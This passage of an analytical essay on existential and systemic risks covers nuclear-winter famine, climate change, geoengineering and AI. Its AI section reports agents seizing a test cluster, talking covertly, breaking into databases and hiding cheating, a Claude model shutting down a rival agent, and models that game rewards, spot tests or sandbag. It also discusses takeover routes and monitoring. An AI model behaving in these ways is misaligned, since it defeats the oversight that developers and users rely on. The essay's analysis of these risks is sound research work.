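Futerman cited the work on pinch points to show that the indirect effects of an eruption can be far larger than its direct ones. The work does show this for financial losses, but it gives almost no information about P(direct | E), because nobody has traced a path from a moderate eruption to extinction or permanent collapse. Its practical value is clearer, because although nobody can prevent an eruption, telecom companies can lay cables along different routes and chipmakers can build factories elsewhere.

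### Famine after a nuclear war

Researchers have traced in much more detail how nuclear war could lead to mass death. Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the targets. Burning cities could also send soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, so it could block sunlight for years.

Xia and colleagues (2022) used a chain of models to estimate how much food would be left after a nuclear war. They started with an assumed amount of soot and used a climate model to calculate the changes in sunlight, temperature and rainfall. They then used a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea. From these results, they calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war, assuming that people had eaten all the stored food in the first.

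| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food by the end of year two (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, with weapons of different sizes. The last row describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies that includes attacks on China. In that war, croplands would be almost 15°C colder on average at the worst point, and the crops in the model would produce about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. In the smallest war, the loss would average 7% over the first five years, still larger than any fall in world harvests since records began in 1961.

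The last column counts the people who would go without food if each country gave as many of its people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest nothing. No government would distribute food exactly this way. Xia and colleagues used the 2010 population, about 6.7 billion in the countries they covered, so the largest war would leave 80% of people without food. The same share of today's population would be well over six billion, and fewer than two billion people might survive. Subtracting the study's five billion from today's eight billion would give three billion survivors, which is too high.

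### How much depends on trade and adaptation

Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade would stop, which has a large effect on their results for smaller wars. They calculated that stopping trade in 2010 without a war would have left about 5% of people, or 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in their smallest war. The wartime figure is lower because they assumed people would eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock.

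If countries shared food equally instead, there would be enough for everyone after the smallest war, even with normal amounts of waste. After a war that produced 27 million tonnes of soot, everyone could survive if households wasted nothing. With 47 million tonnes, there would still be enough if people also ate all the crops grown for animals. After the largest war, equal sharing would not save everyone, because the world's food supply would fall by about 71% even with no household waste and half the animal feed going to people.

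A regional nuclear war would cause global famine mostly through a second failure, the collapse of trade. The war would make that collapse much more likely, since Russia and the United States are large exporters and would have little grain to spare in the colder scenarios. The largest war would be enough by itself to starve most of humanity.

Xia and colleagues also left out ways people could adapt. Farmers might switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and factories could make food from wood or natural gas. People could also grow seaweed, which needs less light than most crops. Preliminary calculations by ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people in such disasters, suggest that rationing, cutting waste and no longer using crops for animal feed or biofuel could roughly triple the food supply after the largest war, without trade. These calculations assume that power grids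 and transport still work.

The famine could be worse than Xia and colleagues estimate because they also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and damage to crops from ultraviolet light. Jehn and colleagues describe a recently identified risk that the ground could freeze deeply enough in a nuclear winter to damage most water pipes north of 25° latitude, which includes nearly all of Europe and the United States. Wind and solar power would also produce less electricity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could overwhelm governments through failures in food, water, power and finance.

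### The dispute over soot

The greatest uncertainty is how much soot a nuclear war would produce. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Reisner and colleagues modelled a nuclear exchange and found that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder consequences. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by the National Academies, requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own. It examined each step from the weapons to the effects on society and found large uncertainties at every one. For example, modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and blast can put out fires as well as start them. Nobody knows how much soot would rise into the stratosphere and how much would fall as black rain within days.

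The committee also thought some earlier studies had assumed too many weapons. It judged that countries would be more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. Its scenario for a major war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia and colleagues' largest case, but it added that the real number could be considerably higher or lower.

Errors at successive steps multiply. Suppose that the countries at war used half as many weapons as Xia and colleagues assumed, that each weapon produced half as much soot, and that half as much of the soot reached the stratosphere:

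150 × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 19 million tonnes

In their results, that much soot would leave roughly a billion people without food, rather than more than five billion, which would still be a global catastrophe by the usual 10% threshold. If each step were instead worse than they assumed, the amount of soot would increase just as quickly, but its effect on sunlight would level off once the sky was dark enough.

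Most newer studies assume that the soot is already in the air. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports on a University of Exeter simulation of a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, which assumed five million tonnes of soot. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, parts of Russia cooled by up to 5°C, and the effects lasted about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot fell on the Southern Hemisphere, where most of the proposed refuges are. The simulation supports the link between soot and cooling, but it cannot show that such a war would produce five million tonnes of soot.

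Ultraviolet light seems to be a smaller danger to people than hunger. Soot heats the stratosphere and damages the ozone layer, which lets more ultraviolet light through once the sky begins to clear. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that after the smallest war, the added ultraviolet light would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. The effect on crops is still unknown and could matter more.

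In an October 2026 lecture, Brian Toon, one of Xia's co-authors, came closest to saying that a nuclear war could kill everyone. According to the lecture announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), deaths from environmental change and the breakdown of society could together approach the population of the planet. Toon compared the soot with the asteroid impact that killed about 75% of species 66 million years ago, but described the impact as more extreme.

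Xia and colleagues, however, found that Australia could feed its people even in the largest war, because its spring wheat would suffer little and might even grow better. They found smaller losses in New Zealand than in most other countries, in line with Boyd and Wilson's work on islands. Refugees could strain both countries, and Australia might be a target because of its alliance with the United States. Still, extinction would require something that killed the people in every such place, and no published model of nuclear winter includes such a cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh also considers direct extinction unlikely. The case for nuclear war as an existential risk therefore depends mainly on whether the survivors could rebuild.

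### Climate change as a direct risk

Climate change acts much more slowly than volcanic eruptions or nuclear war. Ord put the existential risk at one in 1,000, and his main test was whether heat could make the whole planet uninhabitable. John Halstead, a researcher who has reviewed the subject at length, also finds that climate change poses little direct risk of extinction and is not a major contributor to other dangers that could cause it.

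The human body loses heat by sweating, but sweating stops cooling it when the air is hot and humid enough. Physiologists measure this with wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. A 2010 study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber used a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C as the limit of survival. Some regions would exceed that limit for part of the year after about 7°C of global warming, and places where most people now live would do so after 11 or 12°C.

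The limit now looks too high. In experiments at Pennsylvania State University, young, healthy volunteers could no longer keep their body temperature steady at wet-bulb readings of about 31°C in humid air, so dangerous heat would arrive with less warming than the 2010 study suggested. Such heat would not kill everyone, because people could shelter in cooled buildings during the worst hours or move away, and cold regions would remain habitable. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, far below 11°C.

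The second direct route is hunger. Halstead made the case against it in an online exchange with Simon Beard and colleagues, who had published a paper on climate change and global catastrophic risk in 2021. He said that 5°C of warming would typically reduce yields of major crops by up to 20%, whereas studies expected better farming to raise yields by 25% to 150% by 2050. Combining the lowest of these gains with the full loss gives:

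1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0

Harvests would stay the same while the population grew by about a fifth, leaving roughly 17% less food per person. This is a harsh test because it assumes 5°C of warming by 2050, which nobody expects. With the largest gain, harvests would double. Neither result is close to the 90% loss in the worst nuclear winter.

Later research supports losses of about this size. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2025 that each degree of warming would reduce food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of what people need, even after farmers had adapted. Three degrees would therefore mean a loss of about 13%, nearly twice that from the smallest nuclear war. The loss would build up over decades, giving farmers and governments time to respond, but it would also last far longer.

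### Climate change as a systemic risk

Beard and colleagues accept that nobody has a clear and credible account of how climate change would cause a global catastrophe. They compare the field to research on nuclear war before scientists described nuclear winter, when people feared a global disaster but could not explain how it would happen. They therefore suggest starting with the catastrophe and working backwards to the conditions that could produce it.

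Beard and colleagues reason that humans are very adaptable, so a change can defeat them only in certain ways. It can be too large or fast for anyone to adapt to, as a large asteroid impact might be. It can also require more cooperation than people can manage, or work against their attempts to adapt. The researchers doubt that greenhouse warming is large or fast enough, so they concentrate on failures of cooperation and on feedback.

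Beard and colleagues' most distinctive idea is a "global systems death spiral", in which a failing society and a failing environment make each other worse. For example, a drought might cause hunger and political unrest. A government losing control might then stop protecting its forests and rivers, and the damage would make the next drought more harmful. Each of these steps has happened somewhere, but Beard and colleagues leave it to further research to determine whether they could form a loop strong enough to cause a global collapse.

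Halstead replied that their paper overstated the stresses on food. He cited an estimate that phosphate rock, the source of an essential fertiliser, would last another 300 to 400 years. He also asked why countries would not pay for desalination if water became scarce enough to threaten civilisation. Another participant, who had studied food and climate for German policymakers, agreed that a global shortage was very unlikely but worried about local famines, migration and conflict.

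Beard and colleagues replied that they were concerned about the food supply's vulnerability to sudden shocks, not its average size. This distinction is fair, and projections of average yields do not address it. A world that grows plenty of food in most years could still suffer if heatwaves struck several major exporters at once and governments banned exports. But the shock would also have to be more than stocks, substitution and aid could handle, and Beard and colleagues do not estimate how likely that is.

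*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, calls for research on the worst cases of climate change. They argue that scientists have paid too little attention to warming above 3°C, and that climate change could weaken many systems until they fail together. In one scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. These places would include parts of two nuclear-armed countries, so heat could contribute to a war without being its only cause.

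Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had, if anything, studied extreme scenarios too much. Many papers use the highest emissions pathway, which now looks implausible. Both claims can be partly true, because researchers may have run extreme emissions through climate models many times while rarely asking how governments, banks and armies would respond to the resulting warming.

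*Climate Endgame* is a research agenda and gives no probability of extinction. Its strongest point is that a study of heat and average harvests cannot rule out harm from conflict or failed institutions, but leaving those effects out does not show that they are large. Futerman reported that Halstead had not thought cascades worth investigating for his climate report. If so, the disagreement is largely untested. The evidence on climate change's direct effects is reassuring about extinction, but most of the evidence on its indirect effects is missing. Climate change is more plausible as a risk factor than as a direct cause, since it could make wars more likely and leave countries with less money and food when another disaster arrives.

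### Termination shock and the double catastrophe

If warming became severe, governments might turn to solar geoengineering. Aircraft could release sulphur in the stratosphere to imitate the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption. The resulting droplets would fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as greenhouse gas concentrations remained high, which could be centuries.

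If the flights stopped, the planet would warm rapidly towards the temperature it would have reached without them, which researchers call termination shock. Suppose geoengineering had been offsetting 1°C of warming, and most of it returned within ten years. The climate would then change about four times as fast as it does now, giving farmers and wildlife much less time to adjust. The more warming the droplets had offset, the larger the shock would be.

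A brief interruption would do little harm, and if one country stopped the flights, another could send its own aircraft. Futerman therefore thinks a lasting stop is plausible mostly after another global catastrophe. For decades, people might not notice how much depended on the flights. Then a pandemic might kill so many people that nobody could keep the flights going, and rapid warming would damage the survivors' harvests. Seth Baum calls this combination a double catastrophe.

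After a nuclear war, the warming that returns when geoengineering stops would at first offset some of the cooling from soot. The table gives a rough comparison of the two effects, using Xia and colleagues' peak cooling over croplands. It assumes that geoengineering had been hiding 1°C of warming, that all of this warming returned at once, and that the two effects add together.

| After the first disaster | Temperature change without geoengineering | Temperature change if geoengineering stops |
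|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0°C | +1°C |
| Smallest nuclear war, at its coldest | −1.5°C | −0.5°C |
| Largest nuclear war, at its coldest | −14.8°C | −13.8°C |
| Either war, after the soot has cleared | 0°C | +1°C |

The loss of geoengineering makes the pandemic worse. After a small nuclear war, the resulting warming cancels much of the cooling, but after a large one it makes little difference. The benefit would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because the cooling from the soot would peak within a year or two, before the oceans had time to warm. Once the soot cleared, survivors would also have to farm in a hotter climate than before the war.

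The arithmetic is consistent with Futerman's provisional view that geoengineering might slightly moderate the effects of a nuclear war. Two hazards can therefore do less harm together than the sum of the harm each would do alone. His finding concerns only the physical climate. Countries might quarrel over who controls the planet's temperature, and if that made a nuclear war more likely, the added danger could easily outweigh a degree of warmth in the nuclear winter that followed.

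A large volcanic eruption during geoengineering would cause the opposite problem, too much cooling, because its droplets would add to the programme's. But if the people running the programme could still work, they could fly fewer missions until the volcano's droplets had fallen out of the atmosphere.

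## Artificial intelligence as a direct and a systemic risk

Many researchers treat AI as the clearest case of a direct existential risk because an advanced system, unlike a volcano or a soot cloud, might work around attempts to stop it. AI also fits the systemic account, since it could do many kinds of lesser harm at once and leave society too weak to survive a shock. It could also take over so much of people's work that they lose their influence without any disaster.

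### A system that seizes control

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the direct route "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" route. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity cannot recover.

The usual argument for this route combines two claims by Bostrom. The first is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The second is that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In his best-known thought experiment, somebody gives a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any person) the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or use up the resources they need to live.

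Kasirzadeh breaks the route into three steps:

1. A misaligned superintelligence starts the disruption, for example by taking control of computing resources.
2. The disruption spreads quickly, because factories, power grids, markets and communications all have links to the system.
3. Nothing corrects it. More computing power lets the system make better plans, which gain it more power and leave people with fewer ways to intervene.

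The third step makes the outcome permanent. Predators that multiply run short of prey and their numbers fall, but Kasirzadeh sees no such limit on a superintelligence. If people could regain control after a month, the takeover might be a disaster from which they recovered. The argument therefore holds only if the system stays ahead of everyone who tries to stop it, either indefinitely or until nobody is left.

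Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, thinks an AI takeover could happen soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

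Part of Christiano's evidence is an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and the agents took over the cluster of computers running the test. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control.

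Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* interprets the incident differently. It accepts that the agents communicated covertly through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem on the immediate danger, since an agent that breaks into computers is dangerous whatever explains its behaviour. The explanation matters more for the last step to extinction, in which an AI system would have to search for survivors in places that no cascade could reach, and nobody has observed behaviour like that.

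*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires separate evidence that an AI system can do harm, that the harm would spread, that people could not stop it and that they could not recover. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the second. It provides little evidence for the other two, because people regained control.

Another objection is that advanced AI may fail too erratically to carry out a takeover. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic researchers gave models the same problem many times. They found that as tasks got harder, the models' wrong answers varied more from one attempt to the next. They predicted that AI would sometimes cause industrial accidents but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

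If they are right, AI is less of a direct risk than Christiano believes, though still a possible source of systemic failures. Kinne objects that the study could measure errors only on problems with known answers, which the most important uses of AI don't have. The Hugging Face agents also carried out a long and fairly coherent series of actions. A model can make scattered mistakes on individual problems and still achieve a goal if it can notice them and try again.

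### Many harms that build up

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, AI causes a series of disruptions that are not existential individually but gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved.

| Harm | The world of 2040 in the scenario |
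|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake videos and personalised propaganda make reasoned public debate nearly impossible |
| Insecurity | Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs have split the world economy |
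| Rights infringement | AI systems profile people routinely, and many people censor themselves |

An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out. False stories that have circulated for years turn groups against one another, which makes it harder to restore order. Errors in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications get worse as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

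The outcome depends on the earlier harms. In the cyberattack that Blouin and colleagues simulated, there would probably be enough food if people shared it fairly. A society with functioning institutions might manage that, but one whose citizens no longer trusted the government or one another might not. The scenario therefore counts as interacting failures under the test for P(direct | E).

Kasirzadeh argues that the collapse is irreversible because society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. As harms accumulate, each new disruption becomes more likely to reinforce the others than to prompt a repair. This explains why nobody stops the collapse, but not why the survivors and their descendants would never rebuild. A permanent collapse would also require some lasting obstacle, such as exhausted fuels or lost skills. AI might make the loss of skills worse if people had stopped learning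 to do what machines did for them. But a long collapse would shut down most of the AI systems that had helped to cause it, because they need electricity and new chips.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than it once would have, but it does not show that humanity would be unable to recover.

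She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity makes the model more realistic, and that researchers could look for early warning signs and test the idea with simulations. Until somebody does this, her scenario remains a thought experiment that shows how the harms could combine, but not how likely they are to do so.

The two routes need different precautions. To guard against a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced systems, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she suggests a network of regulators that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

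### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a third possibility, in which civilisation keeps working but people lose control of it. This could follow from ordinary incentives as AI systems become better than human experts at more and more jobs, even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system.

People would lose influence in three areas. In the economy, companies would replace workers and then managers with AI, until people had little part in economic decisions. In culture, AI systems would produce most of what people read and watch, and could exploit their audience's weaknesses. In politics, governments would rely on AI to administer the state, which might be efficient but leave citizens with no real say.

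Each change would make the others harder to resist. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has practical reasons to listen to them, but those reasons weaken if machines produce the wealth and staff the offices. This could also make the outcome permanent, because people would lose both control and the means of taking it back, such as the ability to strike, at the same time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it, even if people remain alive and prosperous. People can hand tasks to machines without losing power if voters can still change the rules and institutions can replace an AI system that serves them badly. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore has to show that people would lose these options, not only that they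 would use them less.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out resistance. Their scenarios include feedback that increases the harm but none that slows it. Jedlička thinks it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People interpret events, organise, and sometimes change how a technology develops, so the path could branch or reverse.

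Some stabilising feedback already exists, but it looks weak. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down to let safety work catch up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), outside researchers then found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. An executive who wants to slow down may keep going because competitors would not stop, and the same competitive pressure could overcome resistance elsewhere.

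Resistance to AI can also do harm. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not that AI ever arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a sound bank will fail can make it fail. Fear of losing control to AI, or to another country's AI, might likewise start a conflict before AI is powerful enough to do the damage itself.

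For P(direct | E), gradual disempowerment is closer to the interacting scenarios than to the direct ones, because the causal chain is long and several kinds of failure have to occur together. For example, people who lost influence over the economy but kept control of the government could use it to regain that influence. The classification is not clear-cut, since AI is the source of all the changes and could also be called a single, slow hazard.

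### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in AI

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the disaster researchers' risk equation to AI. They use the equation's multiplication signs only to show that the factors interact. For each factor, they identify a kind of safety research that could reduce it. The measures in the last column of the table are examples.

| Factor | Meaning for AI | Research that reduces it | Something one could measure |
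|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What a system can do, and any tendency to do harm | Alignment, which aims to give systems safe goals | The length of task a system can complete |
| Exposure | The people and systems that it can reach | Monitoring, which detects dangerous behaviour | The number of people who use it |
| Vulnerability | How badly they suffer when something goes wrong | Robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations | How much of a service stops when its operator switches the AI off |

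Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, because the same biological knowledge could help a doctor or someone making a weapon. If someone used that knowledge to release an engineered pathogen, a list like Ord's could put the deaths under either AI or pandemics.

One of the best available measures of the hazard comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers estimate a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.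 The measure covers what a system can do, not what it tends to do, and the results of software tasks are easier to check than those of most other work.

European law uses measures of both hazard and exposure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). This is a rough measure of the hazard. The Digital Services Act places duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a measure of exposure. Hacker and colleagues point out that a threshold based on computing power could miss a small model on which many hospitals or power companies depend.

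Vulnerability is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic who reports that Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. The figure measures use rather than dependence, since staff might still be able to do the work themselves. A better test would be to switch Claude off for a week and see what work stopped.

Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly discuss the vulnerability of AI systems, for example to somebody who tricks them into ignoring their rules, whereas disaster researchers mean the vulnerability of people. A robust AI system could still leave society more vulnerable if everyone forgot how to manage without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss this danger elsewhere as "enfeeblement", and they add a fourth area of research, systemic safety, which aims to reduce hazard, vulnerability and exposure.

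They also divide the equation by people's ability to cope. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, they suggest, this ability might be zero, and the risk would be limitlessly great. Read literally, that would make every existential hazard equally bad, whether its probability was one in ten or one in a billion. Their other way of expressing the idea is more useful. If p is the probability that a system works safely, they count its "nines of reliability" as:

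k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A civilisation with a 99% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe each year (two nines) would last about 100 years on average. With a 99.9% chance (three nines), it would last about 1,000. Each further nine is worth having because nobody recovers from such a catastrophe, whereas most technologies can become safe enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Shared models and interacting agents

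Many organisations now rely on the same few AI models, which exposes them to the kind of common-cause failure that disabled the warehouse's generators. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each check has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous combination of drugs. If the hospitals' errors are independent, an average of ten hospitals miss any given combination. If they all use one model that always misses the same 1% of combinations, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 hospitals miss those combinations and none misses the rest.

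If errors on hard tasks are mostly scattered, as the Anthropic researchers found, hospitals using the same model would fail together less often than this example suggests. A shared model is also easier to repair, because its developer can correct an error everywhere with one update, but this helps only if somebody notices the error before it has done too much damage.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which failures could become systemic:

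- One model that many organisations use makes the same error everywhere.
- Different models fail together because developers trained them on similar data. Trading systems might all sell at once, for example.
- A model inside a large online platform spreads harm through it.
- A model becomes part of an institution, such as a police force that uses biased predictions to decide where to send officers.

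Hacker and colleagues give a real example of the third level. Grok, the chatbot belonging to the social media platform X, produced sexual images of people there on a large scale without their consent. The harm spread widely because so many people could use the model, but it did not make other institutions fail. The four levels classify risks, but Hacker and colleagues do not measure how often each kind of failure occurs.

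AI agents could also cause trouble by reacting to one another, even if each worked as its designers intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores this with two invented scenarios. In the first, agents trade power on an electricity grid. They might all follow the same signals and make prices swing wildly, or learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. They might also develop unplanned ways of communicating. In the second, agents that handle welfare cases end up scoring citizens, although no official decided to create a scoring system.

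These patterns are plausible because similar ones occur among human traders and officials. But automatic responses can also stop a cascade. In a model by Korkali and colleagues, grid operators did this by reducing demand before power lines overloaded. Whether interacting agents make a grid more or less stable will depend on how people design them.

Anthropic has tested a simpler kind of interaction, in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese news report on the experiment, describes how the model Claude Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent. The researchers had designed the conditions to bring out dangerous behaviour, so the result shows that such behaviour can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

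| Example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents took over computers in the Hugging Face incident | Observed, during a test that affected real systems |
| Grok spread sexual images on X | Observed in public use |
| Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent | Controlled experiment |
| Errors became more scattered on harder tasks | Measured on problems with known answers |
| Trading agents destabilise a power grid | Conjecture, from an invented scenario |
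| Many harms combine in a permanent collapse | Conjecture, from a thought experiment |

The observed cases and the experiment each involve one company's systems or one platform. The examples here of failures spreading from one institution to another through AI are all conjecture. That could be because such failures are unlikely, or because institutions have only recently begun to give AI agents much independence.

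### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR then reviewed the evidence for that rating, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published the results in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

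The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

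In terms of the risk equation, Jurkovic and colleagues found that one part of the hazard was small. They were reassured mainly by the models' capabilities, and much less by evidence of the models' tendencies. Their finding is not evidence that exposure or vulnerability was low.

An example with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low rating matters. Suppose that a company's model has a 1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and that if it is capable, the safeguards have a 90% chance of failing. A second company's model has a 90% chance of being capable, but its safeguards have only a 1% chance of failing. If both models would cause a catastrophe whenever they could, the risk is the same:

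first company: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%

second company: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%

If each company's next model is certain to be capable and the safeguards stay as they are, the first company's risk rises to 90% and the second's only to 1%. In practice, the second company's safeguards might become less reliable, because a more capable model could find more ways around them. But the first company's risk is low only while its models' capabilities are limited, so it will rise if those capabilities grow.

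Those limits may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, found that development had become about twice as fast in a year. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace could increase further. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other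 developers go faster.

Even the evidence about capabilities is uncertain. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. A model could also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If models did this often, testers would underestimate the hazard, and the main reason for rating the risk low would be weaker than it appears.

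METR's reviews cover harm that one company's models might cause directly or by speeding up the development of more powerful models. They do not assess whether societies are losing the ability to manage without AI, or whether many small harms are weakening institutions. A company cannot answer those questions just by testing its own models, because the answers also depend on how hospitals, banks and governments use the models and what those institutions could still do if the models failed.
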